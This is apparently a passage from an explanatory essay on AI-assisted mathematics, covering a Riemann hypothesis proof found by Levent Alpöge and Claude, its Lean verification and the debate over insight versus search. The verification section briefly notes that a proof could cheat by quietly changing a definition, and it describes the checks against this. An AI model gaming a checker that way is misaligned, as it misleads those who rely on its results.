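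Claude's method puts the contributions of the zeros into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and uses linear algebra to limit the damage that zeros off the line can do. If there are N zeros in a certain range, the sum of the numbers on the table's diagonal is about N, and the sum of the squares of all its entries is about 4N/3. An inequality then shows that the number of zeros on the line is at least about

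4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3.

Here 4N is four times the diagonal sum, and 2N reflects that the zeros on and off the line can't add up to more than N. A better table raises the result slightly, to 67.25%.

Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going", so the model itself had to choose which earlier work to combine. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students didn't make the comparable step without a hint. But the literature did contain a hint, since two mathematicians had already asked what would follow if someone could remove the assumption from Montgomery's proof. The main sources also came from the same part of number theory, so the discovery, though impressive, was mostly near transfer.

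### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a full proof. Three months later, on 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had found together by a different route. It also covers a broader statement, the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which attributes some ideas to him and others to Claude. The starting point was a version of the hypothesis for polynomials, which behave like whole numbers in many ways, such as factoring into "prime" polynomials. Mathematicians proved this version long ago, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler method.

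Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. For example, (x − 1)²(x − 2)² has degree 4 and two roots, each counted twice. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots counted in this way. If k points are each a root m times, then km ≤ D, so k ≤ D/m. To show that there are few points of some kind, one can therefore look for a polynomial of low degree with high multiplicity at all of them.

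This is hard to imitate with whole numbers, because one detects multiplicity in a polynomial by differentiating it, and there is no obvious way to differentiate the number 12. Alpöge saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. They then looked at chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one type of highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift does part of what multiplicity does for polynomials. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should be about √X lifts long. Alpöge expected this idea to astonish other mathematicians.

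Alpöge had spent years preparing to work on the hypothesis, but he says he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof relies on, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. OpenAI also contributed indirectly, with a related result it announced on 6 October, where the timeline of the discovery begins. The final proof was complete by 16 November.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. First, the chains of lifts and much other number theory give an upper limit on certain sums over primes. Second, a zero to the right of Riemann's line would make these sums sometimes exceed the limit, so there is no such zero. Third, the zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there can't be any to the left either.

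The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, on a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The Langlands program is a network of proposed connections between number theory and other parts of mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who similarly thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

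According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this proof seems to have required the human guide's expertise, unlike other recent results from AI. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, and the August result is better evidence of what a model can do without mathematical advice.

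### How people checked it

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. They had checked four things:

- The Lean version of the hypothesis really states the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
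- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
- The code proves that statement and not an easier one. Someone could otherwise cheat by quietly changing a definition, so two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
- Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check found the proof relies on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed the same kinds of check.

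People still don't understand the proof well. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its November draft still relied on 13 statements it didn't prove. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Still, the checks show that whatever Claude and Alpöge carried over from polynomials to whole numbers worked, unlike the many analogies that sound profound but lead nowhere.

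Few people had expected this. In October, Tao had said on a podcast that the problem was out of reach for AI and needed something beyond current systems. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035. This is a reason to be careful with arguments that rely on an expert's sense of what machines will never do.

### A map of five proofs

Mathematicians had been saying that proofs found with AI span more fields than human proofs do. Tony Zador tried to measure this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics and then, with Claude's help, assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to these fields. AI helped find two of the proofs, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. People found the other three, including Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

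Zador calculated two figures for each proof. The first is the effective number of fields, which is 4 if the steps are spread evenly over four fields and lower if most of them are in one. The second is the share of links that join steps in different fields, where two steps are linked if one uses the other. The Riemann proof had the highest value on both, with an effective number of 12 fields and 29% of its links between fields.

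The method is rough. Zador says he isn't a mathematician and that the whole analysis was automatic. It assigned each file of code to a field based on the names in it, and for two of the proofs it used only file names, but a file about geometry may contain a lot of algebra. A proof of 17 million lines also has more room to draw on other fields than a short one, so the figures for the 76,000-line version would be interesting.

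The comparison also can't show that the proof is broad because AI produced it. The Riemann hypothesis is connected to much of mathematics, and a human proof might have been just as broad. To separate the two explanations, Zador would need several theorems that people and AI systems had each proved independently. His map does support the narrower claim that this proof draws heavily on links between fields.

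### Insight or search?

Someone who thinks computers can generalise will see the proof as an example of what was supposed to be impossible. A program helped to apply an idea about polynomials to whole numbers, using tools from many other fields, and solved a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years. In March 2026 Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected, and as far as mathematicians can yet tell, this one did not need a new type.

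Roli and colleagues could answer that this was only a search inside a fixed formal system. Lean's rules never change, and every theorem follows from its axioms, so in their terms the proof was made of LEGO bricks. Zador partly agrees, comparing Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by examining far more moves than a person could.

Roli and colleagues use Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as their example of insight, but it is also a path from the axioms through a formal system, and people have written it out in Lean too. If finding that path took insight, Roli and colleagues can't dismiss the Riemann proof just because such a path existed.

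The comparison with Deep Blue also misrepresents how Claude searched. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In August, Claude tried 650 ideas, then worked for a day and a half. Even if a proof involved only 1,000 choices between two options, there would be about 10³⁰¹ ways to make them, so a search as small as Claude's can succeed only if something has already eliminated nearly all the bad options. What Claude had learned from the mathematical literature did this. Zador himself thinks the search depended on training in every field. "Search" and "transfer" therefore describe two aspects of the same process.

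The goal was also set by a person, but human mathematicians often work on problems set by others too. Riemann stated his hypothesis long before anyone now working on it was born, and Wiles didn't invent Fermat's problem. The objection is stronger for the smaller decisions along the way. Alpöge chose the simplified setting and saw what it corresponded to in the real problem, much as Gick and Holyoak told some of their students that the fortress story might help.

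De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The rules of chess determine what counts as winning, but mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking and which definitions are worth making. Proving a famous old conjecture doesn't test that ability, so it doesn't rule out Jaeger's view that judgment is more than problem solving.

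Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check with certainty whether an answer is right. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. That includes many tasks, among them much of programming, but it may not include looking after a child in an unfamiliar home. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about domains where mistakes are hard to detect or practice is slow and dangerous.

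### Could a machine have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that goes beyond proving a given statement. According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

General relativity is a good choice because most of the ingredients already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and two years later he realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's law predicted, by about 43 arcseconds per century. Riemann and others had worked out the geometry of curved spaces for reasons unrelated to gravity. Einstein needed that geometry but didn't know it well, so in 1912 he turned to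 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, who introduced him to it. The discovery of general relativity is therefore another case of far transfer in which even an exceptional person benefited from a hint.

The 1911 limit would prevent the system from simply remembering the answer, as long as nothing later slipped into the training data. Even a modern introduction to an old physics book could spoil the test. Researchers who already know the answer might also give it away in their questions. Asking what was wrong with the physics of 1911 would be much fairer than asking for a theory of gravity based on curved space, which would be a very large hint.

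A failure would be hard to interpret. People had written far less by 1911 than they have now, so the system might fail because it had too little text to learn from. Vafa and colleagues' network faced a smaller version of the same task, and it learned to predict orbits without recovering Newton's law. But it had seen only the positions of planets, whereas Newton and Einstein could draw on a great deal of other knowledge.

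The Riemann proof resembles Hassabis's test in that the training data ended before the answer existed. But Alpöge and Claude knew exactly which statement they were trying to prove, whereas Einstein had to decide what a theory of gravity should explain and find the right concepts for it. He also couldn't run a program to check whether he had succeeded.
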